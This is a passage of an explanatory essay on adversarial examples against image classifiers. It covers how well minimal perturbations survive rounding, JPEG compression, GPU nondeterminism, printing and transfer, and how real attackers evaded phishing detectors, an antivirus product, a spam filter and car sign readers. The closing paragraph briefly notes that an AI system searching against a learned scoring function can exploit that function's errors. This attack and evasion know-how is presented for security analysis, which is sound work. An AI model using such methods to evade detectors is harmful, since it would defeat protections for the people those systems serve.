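DeepFool overshoots the decision boundary by 2%, so the error survives only if at least 98% of the perturbation's effect remains. If the clean logit gap is 10, an error at 90% confidence overshoots by 22% ($s = 1.22$) and can lose up to 18% of the effect before it disappears. An error at 99% confidence can lose up to 31%.

With logits 100 times larger, as in the earlier distillation example, an error at 99% confidence would disappear if the perturbation lost half a percent of its effect. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that an error will survive, unless the surplus is also a sizeable share of the clean gap.

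A survival test needs a control, because a bad photograph can make a classifier mislabel an image that nobody attacked. Let $E$ be the set of inputs the attack turned into errors, and let $T$ be the later change. The survival rate is

$$V=\frac{\sum_{i\in E}\mathbb{I}\left(\hat{y}(T(x_i))=y_i\right)\,\mathbb{I}\left(\hat{y}(T(x_i'))\ne y_i\right)}{\sum_{i\in E}\mathbb{I}\left(\hat{y}(T(x_i))=y_i\right)}$$

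so it counts only those images whose unaltered version keeps its right label after the same change. If the system acts on a threshold, the tester should count wrong actions instead of wrong labels.

| Later change | Test | Result that counts as survival |
|---|---|---|
| Saving as an 8-bit image | Save the image without compression, reopen it and classify the reopened file | The label is still wrong |
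| Compression and resizing | Send the file through the system's own resizing, and through JPEG at the quality settings it uses | The label is wrong at every setting |
| Different processors | Classify the same file 1,000 times on each type of processor, with and without other jobs running | The label is wrong in every run |
| Printing and photographing | Print the clean and altered images and take ten photographs of each, varying angle and light | The altered print is wrong in at least five photographs, and the clean print is right in most |
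| A different model | Classify the file with a separately trained model that the attack never used | The second model is wrong, though it labels the clean image correctly |

The cut-offs are matters of judgement. An error that survives one time in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times, but an attacker with a single attempt needs one that survives much more often.

### Saving the image

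Most attacks treat brightness as a continuous quantity, but an 8-bit image has only 256 levels. Suppose a greyscale image has 5,000 pixels that affect the classifier, which is linear with two classes, and the right class leads by 10.2. For 1,000 of the pixels, a change of one grey level in the right direction reduces this lead by 0.006. For the other 4,000 it reduces the lead by 0.002. The shortest route to the boundary changes each pixel in proportion to its influence, and an attack with a 2% overshoot produces these changes:

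| Pixels | Effect per level | Change found by the attack | Effect on the lead | Change after rounding | Effect after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.2 levels | 7.2 | 1 level | 6.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.002 | 0.4 levels | 3.2 | 0 levels | 0 |
| Total | | | 10.4 | | 6.0 |

Before rounding, the wrong class leads by 0.2 with 55% confidence, and after rounding, the right class leads by 4.2 with 98.5% confidence. Rounding erased every change smaller than half a level, and in this example those changes accounted for almost a third of the attack's effect.

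Rounding does much less harm to larger changes. If each change spans several levels, the rounding errors are about as likely to help the attacker as to hurt, so they mostly cancel. With the same weights, they would typically shift the lead by only about 0.07, so the surplus of 0.2 would usually survive.

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, derive the cost in distortion for such larger changes. If the perturbation has L2 size $\rho$ before rounding, the image has $n$ values and the levels are $\Delta$ apart, then the expected squared size afterwards is

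$$\mathbb{E}(D^2)=\rho^2+\frac{n\Delta^2}{12}$$

A colour image for Inception v3 has 268,203 values, so rounding increases a perturbation of size 2 to about 2.08. The formula does not hold for the smallest perturbations. A perturbation of size 0.16, spread evenly over the image, would change each value by 0.08 of a level, so rounding would remove it completely.

Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks with and without rounding. Rounding reduced success most for a short version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, from 97% to 87%. Most other success rates barely changed, and a few were higher with rounding. Perturbation size changed more. Their own attack still succeeded on every ImageNet photograph when it had to produce 8-bit images, but the average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 0.16 to 0.28. The attack rounded at every step, so later steps could compensate for the rounding.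 When it rounded only at the end, the average was 1.43.

An attacker can also repair the image after rounding. Carlini and Wagner round to the nearest level and, where this weakens the attack, search for single-pixel changes that restore it. They report that this search never failed. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. In the worked example, moving 734 of the more influential pixels by a second level would restore a surplus of 0.2 and make the perturbation 24% larger than it was before rounding. Rounding therefore invalidates the result of a test that ignored it more often than it stops an attacker who corrects for it.

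### Compression and resizing

JPEG compression stores fine detail less precisely than broad shapes, and shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. If an attack raises one pixel by two levels and lowers its neighbour by two, averaging the pair removes the change. A change with the same sign across a whole patch would survive.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested several digital transformations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with Inception v3 as the classifier. They used three fixed-budget attacks: the one-step fast gradient sign method, an iterative version they introduced, and another iterative attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that are classified correctly again after the transformation.

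With perturbations of up to 16 grey levels, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the errors from the one-step attack and the basic iterative attack, and fewer than 20% of those from the least-likely-class attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks, but no transformation destroyed every error.

All three attacks could use the full 16 levels. Carlini and Wagner's smallest untargeted changes on the same network averaged about one level, so compression would probably destroy more of them, though this experiment did not test that. An attacker who knows how a system resizes uploads can include that step in the search, and a tester should do the same before concluding that resizing protects the system.

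### Numerical differences between processors

The same network can give the same file different labels, because computers round the results of additions and the order of the additions affects the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum among many parallel units, and for some operations the order of the additions varies from run to run.

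Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, tested whether small numerical differences in the score can change a label. They placed an input exactly on the boundary of a linear classifier with 1,000 input features, where the score should be zero. Over 1,000 identical runs in 64-bit arithmetic, the score varied by about 0.9 billionths in either direction. Deliberately reordering the sum gave a range of about 3 billionths. They then moved the input away from the boundary in steps of a trillionth. The label stopped changing after 700 steps in the repeated runs, and after 2,400 steps across all the orderings they simulated. The pattern was similar at lower precision, but the ranges were larger.

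The order of additions also depends on what else the GPU is doing. The researchers ran large matrix multiplications alongside the classifier and searched for the matrix size that most often produced the label they wanted. For inputs close enough to the boundary, this worked at least 82.7% of the time.

They then tested a graph neural network, which labels the nodes in a network of linked items. They trained 100 copies and counted correct labels among 500 nodes, first with a fixed order of additions and then over 10,000 runs in which the order could vary. A node counted as wrong if any run mislabelled it. For the background job, they required the wrong label in at least 75% of 1,000 runs. The last column gives the estimated result for the worst possible ordering.

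| Attack on the input | Fixed order | Free order | Chosen background job | Estimated worst ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| PGD, scale 0.001 | 348 | 348 | 348 | 348 |
| PGD, scale 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Search for a near-tie, scale 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

Ordinary variation between runs left all four averages unchanged. The chosen background job reduced the number of correct labels by 13, or 2.6 percentage points, in each of the last two rows. Shanmugavelu and colleagues give the largest drop as 4.6%, which does not match these counts. The counts varied between the 100 trained copies, with a standard deviation of 21 around the average of 303, so the effect is small compared with the differences between copies.

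The experiment counted correct labels that became wrong. Near a tie, the same variation should also be able to undo a minimal-perturbation attack by making a wrong label correct. Rounding errors this small should not normally overcome a surplus of 0.2, but a search that repeatedly halves its distance to the boundary could stop close enough for the label to change between runs.

Running the network at lower precision, as small devices often do, is a bigger change because it moves the boundary. *David and Goliath* (2024) found that, across several precision levels, inputs were on average further from the boundary at lower precision. Of its white-box attacks, only AutoAttack and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner produced examples that transferred well between levels; DeepFool did not. A tester who attacks the full-precision version of a phone app's model should therefore rerun the examples on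 the version the phone uses.

### Printing and photographing

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to test whether very small perturbations could fool a neural network through a camera. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and cropped the photographs automatically. They deliberately did not control the angle, distance or lighting, and did nothing to help the perturbations survive.

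Each experiment used 102 images. In the average case, the researchers picked them at random. In the preselected case, they kept only images that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly, with at least 80% confidence, after the attack. They expected an attacker to do best by choosing such images. The destruction rates were:

| Budget, in grey levels | One-step, average | One-step, preselected | Iterative, average | Iterative, preselected | Least likely class, average | Least likely class, preselected |
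|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. With random images and a budget of 16, the least-likely-class attack reduced accuracy to 1% on the digital files but only to 60% on the photographs. The one-step attack reduced accuracy to about 36% on both.

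Preselection helped the one-step attack at every budget and hurt both iterative attacks at every budget. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values that are lost when the image is photographed. The iterative attacks had a large surplus, as defined above, but too little of their effect survived the camera. Preselection may also have favoured images whose correct label was unusually hard to change, since the formula for the 80% threshold uses the paper's symbol for an unaltered image. Each rate is based on at most 102 images, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their size.

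The destruction rate also doesn't account for errors that the camera causes by itself. In the preselected group for the least-likely-class attack at a budget of 2, the network mislabelled 6.9% of the adversarial photographs and 7.8% of the clean ones, so there is no sign that any of the attack's effect survived.

All of these attacks used a fixed perturbation budget, and destruction generally increased as the budget shrank. This suggests that minimal perturbations would often fail once printed, but the experiments didn't test them directly.

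Kurakin and colleagues expected attacks designed with the camera in mind to do better. That same year, Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition systems with printed images. Their attack changed only the pixels on a pair of glasses frames but could change them by a large amount, and it included features meant to make it work in practice. Later physical attacks, such as the altered stop signs mentioned in the first section, commonly optimise over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions, and accept a larger, often visible change. Reliable physical attacks are therefore poor evidence that the smallest digital perturbation would work in the physical world.

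### A different model

Attackers who can't inspect a product's model can build adversarial examples on a surrogate model and hope that they transfer to the real one. Carlini and Wagner tested how the margin κ affects transfer. They trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST digits, attacked one, and tried the adversarial examples on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

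Softmax confidence would not have reflected much of this improvement, because with ten classes it is already at least 99.96% at κ = 10, and about half of the rise in transfer came between κ = 10 and κ = 20. Transfer can also increase while confidence stays low, as it did in the attack that raised two wrong classes at once. To predict transfer, a tester should therefore record how far the wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's.

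*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* gives a formula for what happens on the target model. If the loss is roughly linear and the attacker makes an L2 change of size ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by

$$\Delta\ell=\epsilon\,\cos\theta\;\|\nabla_x\ell_{\text{target}}\|_2$$

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The attack does more damage if the target is sensitive to its input and if the gradients point in similar directions. A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss would change if it were trained on a different sample of data. If it would change a lot, the attack may settle on a weakness peculiar to that one surrogate.

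Minimal perturbations transfer poorly because the surrogate's and target's gradients point in different directions. Suppose both models are linear, with an angle $\theta$ between their gradients, and their boundaries are equally far from the input. A perturbation of $s$ times that distance along the surrogate's gradient flips the target's label only if $s\cos\theta > 1$. DeepFool's 2% overshoot is enough only if the cosine exceeds 0.98. If the cosine is 0.5, the perturbation must be more than twice the minimal size. A minimal perturbation can still transfer if the target's boundary is closer than the surrogate's.

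One of the experiments behind the formula used the digits 8 and 9, with targets and surrogates trained on different samples of 5,900 digits. For each learning algorithm, the version with stronger regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, had smaller gradients and was harder to attack. Simpler models also tended to make better surrogates. The evasion attacks all maximised confidence within a budget, and the paper cites earlier work for the claim that such examples transfer better than minimal ones. Carlini and Wagner's κ experiment is therefore more direct evidence for that claim, although it covers only two small networks and handwritten digits.

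Recent benchmarks include larger models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that examples made on adversarially trained models transferred significantly better than those made on ordinary ones. Smoother gradients may be the reason, which would fit the third factor above. A defender who publishes a robust model may therefore give attackers a better surrogate, and a tester who uses only ordinary surrogates may underestimate transfer. *DASH* (2025) combines several attacks and reports transfer between convolutional networks and a transformer. Its average success rate was about 10% to 12% above the best earlier attack's on three of four models and about the same on the fourth.

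*Defense That Attacks* shows that adversarial examples still transfer between current architectures with a budget of 16 grey levels, roughly 16 times the average change in Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L∞ attack on ImageNet. Testing whether the smallest perturbations also transfer would require a benchmark that raises κ from zero on the same models and records the size of the change and the surplus at each step.

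## Comparing the test with what real attackers do

In a minimal-perturbation test, the attacker starts from an input they did not choose, can usually compute the model's gradients, may query the model thousands of times per image, and tries to change the input as little as possible. Few people who attack deployed systems work under those conditions. Some have much less access than the test allows, and many have much more freedom to alter the input, so the same test result can overstate the threat from one attacker and understate it from another.

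### Questions about the attacker

To use a laboratory result to estimate the threat, a tester has to replace each assumption in the test with a fact about the system.

| Question | Usual assumption in the test | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | A wrong label | Which action by the system brings them money, entry or disruption, and whether they have an easier way to get it |
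| What access do they have? | A full copy of the model | Whether they have a copy, see its scores, or see only what the system does |
| How many queries can they make? | Thousands per input | How many attempts they get before the operator blocks them or retrains the model |
| Does anyone look at the input? | Somebody would notice a larger change | Whether a person sees the input, and whether that person has an original to compare it with |
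| Does the change have to be small? | Yes, in a stated norm | What the input must still do, such as carry an advertisement or run as a program |

The answers affect each other. A person with only one attempt needs an attack that works the first time, but that reliability is unnecessary for someone who can try 10,000 times and fail on nearly all of them.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) propose making a rough estimate of how likely an attack is by weighing the attacker's likely gain against the cost of the attack. The defender then considers the damage and compares the resulting risk with the price of a countermeasure. Computing time may be a small part of the attacker's cost. The paper quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks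 without recognisable marks, and that optimising an adversarial example is comparatively cheap.

### What the attacker has to preserve

The best-known sceptical treatment of small perturbations comes from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers on defences shared the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may alter it within a fixed norm. They asked which real attackers would have to play by those rules, and distinguished five levels of freedom:

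- *Indistinguishable change.* The attacker receives an input and must alter it so that nobody can tell it from the original.
- *Content-preserving change.* The attacker receives an input and may alter it visibly if the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but the viewers will put up with cropping or an added border.
- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may submit anything that looks genuine. A banned visitor can wear any disguise that the guards would take for a real face.
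- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may build the input from scratch if it does its job. Spam has to carry its advertisement and malware has to run.
- *Unconstrained input.* The attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. They grant that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny or may work for longer. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change can use a visible one or start from a different input.

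They also examined scenarios that researchers had offered as motivation. A driver might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person reviewing the photograph can still read the plate correctly. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat both. A fraudster might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but the bank can reverse the payment once a teller compares it with the image, so a traditional forgery may work better. At a guarded entrance, specially patterned glasses might fool the camera, but a good prosthetic mask could fool the guard as well.

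Gilmer and colleagues based this evidence on reasoning about what attackers would prefer, not on interviews with attackers. They describe their scenarios as sketches that do not reflect a complete understanding of each threat. In 2018 they found no case in which an attacker needs the norm to be small. This does not prove that none exists, but it does leave anyone who presents a small-norm result as a security finding with the burden of identifying such an attacker.

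### Errors that need no perturbation

An attacker who can choose the input may not have to change it, because every classifier with a nonzero error rate mislabels some ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "test set attack" for submitting ordinary inputs in the hope of an error. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, found many such errors without knowing anything about the model and posted them on Twitter. Some of the photographs showed ordinary objects, including a granola bar and a traffic cone.

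This kind of attacker can also select for high-confidence errors. Suppose a classifier makes errors with at least 90% confidence on 1% of ordinary images. Someone who submits 100 random images has a 63% chance of getting at least one such error, and 300 images raise the chance to 95%. A minimal-perturbation test misses these errors because it starts from images that the classifier labels correctly.

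Visible changes that cause errors can be nearly as easy to find. Gilmer and colleagues took the strongest known defence for handwritten digits, a network trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3, which nobody had yet broken within that limit. When they altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to zero, although a person could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, with a median of six queries per error and no access to the model's weights.

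Gilmer and colleagues argue that a defence should count as making a system less secure if it increases errors on ordinary data, because it gives the attacker more inputs to choose from. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate subsection of the paper. He argues that the volume of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable, and common to many models. The errors found by the fast gradient sign method occupy zero volume in the input space, yet an attacker can find one almost every time on most undefended models. This is a good reason to keep testing small perturbations even if larger ones are also available, since a reliable way to find errors is more useful to an attacker than a large number of errors that are hard to locate.

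### What security teams have found

To find real attacks, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The search missed any attacks that nobody noticed or that people reported in other words, and it does not cover the years since.

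They then examined the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website. The detector uses several image classifiers and gives each page a confidence score. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends those it is uncertain about to human analysts. The study covered 40 of the most frequently imitated domains during July 2022. The detector had marked 9,174 of hundreds of thousands of inputs as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 screenshots of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

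The attackers had mostly tampered with company names and logos:

| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Added duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised words such as "password" | 6 |
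| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one method. None of the methods needs a gradient, and phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers probably guessed, but acknowledge that proving how a given page was made would require asking the attacker.

The study examined only pages that left the detector uncertain, which is a sensible place to look for attacks that stop near the decision boundary. But the detector would have allowed any phishing page it confidently classified as harmless, and that page would not have been in the sample. The study therefore can't show that real evasions have low confidence. Visual inspection may also have missed changes too small to see. The study provides firmer evidence that simple, visible edits were common enough to find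 by hand and left a commercial detector uncertain.

Attackers also have to get past more than one classifier. David Freeman of Meta, a co-author of the study, described how Facebook fights spam. The company first checks whether an action comes from a script, then whether the account is fake or stolen, then whether its behaviour resembles that of an ordinary user. The models that judge the content itself, the usual subject of research papers, come last. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer caught it. The first layer alone prevents the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need.

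Facebook may also limit how many actions an account can take if its fake-account detector rates the account as suspicious, but with too little confidence for a ban. A low-confidence error by this layer can therefore still slow the next stage of the attack.

### Larger changes and higher confidence

Attackers who can make large, visible changes have no reason to stop at the decision boundary. A phisher who has already replaced a logo can keep editing until the detector labels the page harmless with high confidence.

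Attackers without gradients get less from each change. In the linear model, if an attacker's edits have a cosine of 0.1 with the most effective direction, they must be ten times the smallest possible size to reach the boundary. With a clean logit gap of 10, reaching 99% confidence then takes a change only 46% larger, the same proportion as for an attacker with gradients. An attacker who can make changes ten times the minimum size can often make them 46% larger.

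A 2021 contest gives direct evidence of how confident such errors can be. Contestants had to edit the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same in a browser but evaded seven detectors. They could submit as many versions as they liked and saw the phishing probability the detectors assigned to each one. An evasion counted only if that probability was below 0.1. If the score behaved like a two-class softmax output, the detector had to be more than 90% confident that the page was harmless, which means a logit gap of more than about 2.2, compared with zero at the decision boundary.

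According to Apruzzese and colleagues, who obtained the contest data, four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The lowest total is fewer than five queries per successful evasion, compared with the 2,000 per image that the AttackBench comparison allowed. Contestants could change the code as much as they wanted, provided the page looked the same, so no pixel norm would have measured their changes.

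Contestants could make few queries and still do a lot of work. The winning team, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, submitted its last entry on day 42 after watching how others were doing. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries probably automated most of its attempts. Limiting queries would hinder that team most and might barely slow down the experts.

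The contest's rules let contestants see a numerical score. The criminals whose pages appeared in the phishing logs could learn the outcome only by subscribing to the security product, visiting their own page through it, and waiting to see whether the page was blocklisted. An attacker who can't see the score has no direct way to know when an error has become confident, so access to scores may matter more to the confidence of real errors than the size of the permitted change.

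### Malware and spam filters

Some attackers can get much closer to the white-box conditions of the laboratory because they can buy the product that contains the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes an attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning. Cylance also had a list of trusted features to prevent false alarms. Researchers recovered this list from the product, copied strings associated with trusted programs into malicious files, and got the detector to classify the files as harmless.

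The added strings could be long, because a malicious file works just as well with unused text in it. Raff and colleagues report only the verdict, not a score. The researchers reported the weakness to the company, which took steps to fix it. Raff and colleagues treat the case as a realistic threat that may never have occurred outside the research. They note that the researchers had rediscovered the "good word" attack, in which spammers add innocent words to a message.

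Attackers can also build a copy of the model. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's spam filter by training an imitation on the metadata that the filter adds to emails. An operator who assumes that attackers have no access to the model should therefore check what the system reveals in its ordinary output.

Raff and colleagues are generally sceptical about adversarial attacks on companies. They consider white-box evasion impractical against a typical company, since anyone with that much access probably has easier ways to do damage. They consider evasion with partial or minimal knowledge realistic, but cite a test in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. The main exceptions to their scepticism are companies that have already had data stolen and products that run on the customer's machine, such as antivirus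 software.

Carlini (2021), in slides urging researchers to attack real systems, makes a similar distinction between uses. Someone attacking an online content filter can make only a limited number of queries and does not know the network or how the service processes images. Someone attacking a malware detector may be able to make almost no queries and may not know which features it uses. Carlini says the kind of norms used for images "don't matter" for malware.

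### Traffic signs in commercial cars

Road signs are the standard example of a physical attack with serious consequences. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical adversarial attack on a commercial classification system. The attackers had only black-box access to a car's sign reader. They tailored the perturbations to speed limit signs so that people would be less likely to notice the changes, and they report that the printed signs consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions.

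A broader test produced much weaker results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from major brands, all 2023 or 2024 models. They used visible stickers to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two publicly available sign detectors and hoped the attacks would transfer to the cars. They reproduced three published attacks in 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, and drove past each altered sign three times.

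Two of the 30 combinations worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Those papers' average transfer rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would succeed. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two that worked had a published rate of 18.9%.

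Each combination's failure is weak evidence on its own, because an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in 16. The overall pattern is more persuasive, since 28 combinations failed in all 84 of their runs. However, the researchers drove at only 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine.

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the dashboard display failed to show a sign when it should have. They could not see any confidence scores, and hiding a sign only requires a score below the system's threshold, so a successful attack does not imply high confidence.

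Part of the explanation for the failures may lie in how the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, and forgot it only after passing it. This memory affects two types of attack in opposite ways:

- To hide a sign, the attack must succeed at *every* moment when the car could detect it. If it succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign from the system only 35% of the time.
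- To make the car see a sign that isn't there, the attack needs to succeed only *once*. If it succeeds just 10% of the time at each of the ten moments, it still fools the system 65% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with this memory included, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. But memory can't fully explain the results on the car park roof. The one car without it resisted all the attacks, and the car that missed the stop signs was one of the three that had it.

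Putting these cases side by side shows how little they resemble a minimal-perturbation test:

| Case | Access | Change | Score reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Delayed sight of a blocklist | Visible edits to names and logos | Uncertain, by selection | Detector referred the pages to analysts |
| Phishing contest, 2021 | Scores, with unlimited queries | Any code that left the page looking the same | Phishing probability below 0.1 | Four teams evaded every detector |
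| Cylance | A copy of the product | Text added to a malicious file | Harmless verdict, no score reported | Company took steps to fix the weakness |
| Commercial cars | Public detectors only | Visible stickers | Hidden from the testers | 2 of 30 combinations worked |

None of the attackers in the table had to minimise a norm. The contest is the only case with a known and demanding score, and the errors there were confident.

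### When a more robust model pays off

An operator who finds that attacks are possible still has to decide whether to replace the model with one that resists them better, usually at some cost in ordinary accuracy. Raff and colleagues offer a simple break-even calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model is equally accurate on attacked and clean inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then do equally well when

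$$z = Ap$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%.

Measured results allow a less generous assumption about the robust model. In Grabinski and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, choosing the best adversarially trained network over the ordinary one loses 8 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and gains 45 under PGD. If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the networks break even at

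$$p = \frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.45k}$$

If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, attacks would have to make up about 15% of all inputs before the robust network became the better choice. If an attack does ten times as much harm, the figure falls to 1.7%. A photograph-sorting app is unlikely to reach either level. A spam filter might receive far more than 15% hostile messages, but its attackers would not limit themselves to small-norm perturbations, so the 45-point gain might shrink or disappear.

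### Why study changes that nobody would use?

A weakness can be worth understanding even if it isn't the one an attacker would choose. In *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, Catherine Olsson separates two reasons for caring about adversarial examples: they may threaten a real system, or they may be an unsolved research problem. She thinks machine learning experts usually know the difference, but journalists and people working on policy often miss it.

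A commenter on her post was less sure about the experts, because many papers study imperceptible changes without stating which of the two reasons the work is based on. Gilmer and colleagues found the same confusion in several papers they reviewed, which called small perturbations a major security concern without describing an attack in which the perturbation had to be small.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, co-inventor of the Carlini-Wagner attack, takes a position close to Olsson's. He says an image of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole is "not a real threat". He thinks the example is important because it points to a fundamental weakness of machine learning models, that someone can easily make them perform badly in settings that do matter.

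This defence of the research is stronger if solving the small-norm problem helps with other problems. Goodfellow and colleagues meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues reported that the best solutions were trained directly against the chosen norm and seemed not to generalise. Stutz and colleagues' later results fit that assessment, since networks trained against small L∞ changes failed on almost every image under the L2 and L1 attacks.

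The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives a different reason to care about adversarial errors, which does not depend on an attacker. If a classifier that seems to recognise birds changes its answer after an invisible alteration, it has learned a category other than "bird" that happens to match ours on ordinary photographs. The essay argues that this is a problem for anyone who needs to know what a system has learned.

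Two experiments suggest different explanations for adversarial errors. In the first, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial images with seemingly wrong labels, such as pictures of birds that had been altered so that another network would call them bicycles, and were then labelled "bicycle". The new network still did well on unaltered photographs. The invisible patterns added to the images must therefore have been useful clues to the label, and the original network had not simply malfunctioned by using them.

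The second used an artificial task with two classes of points, lying on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on ten million new ones. But it had learned the boundary between the classes only approximately. The boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so some points on the spheres were on the wrong side of it. A deliberate search could find these errors even though ordinary testing could not.

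The essay also describes the effects of successful training against attacks. Guy Gaziv and colleagues took adversarially trained image networks and searched for image changes with an L2 norm of up to 30 (two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130) that altered the networks' labels. These changes also altered the judgements of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not. The networks had apparently come to rely on features closer to the ones people use. A commenter on the essay disputes this reading, arguing that adversarial training only makes a network rely less on certain features and doesn't fix the underlying problem.

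A minimal perturbation shows a tester where the classifier's decision boundary lies and what kind of change crosses it. The classifier's confidence in the error hardly matters for this purpose, because an error at 51% confidence shows these things as well as one at 99%. The tester can look at the altered image and ask whether a person would also have changed their answer.

The essay's final concern is AI systems that use a learned function to judge how good an action is, then search for the actions that score highest. A function that is right about nearly all natural inputs may be badly wrong about the unusual ones the search finds. Although nobody intends any harm, the search resembles a maximum-confidence attack more than a minimal-perturbation one, because nothing limits it to small changes or makes it stop at a decision boundary.
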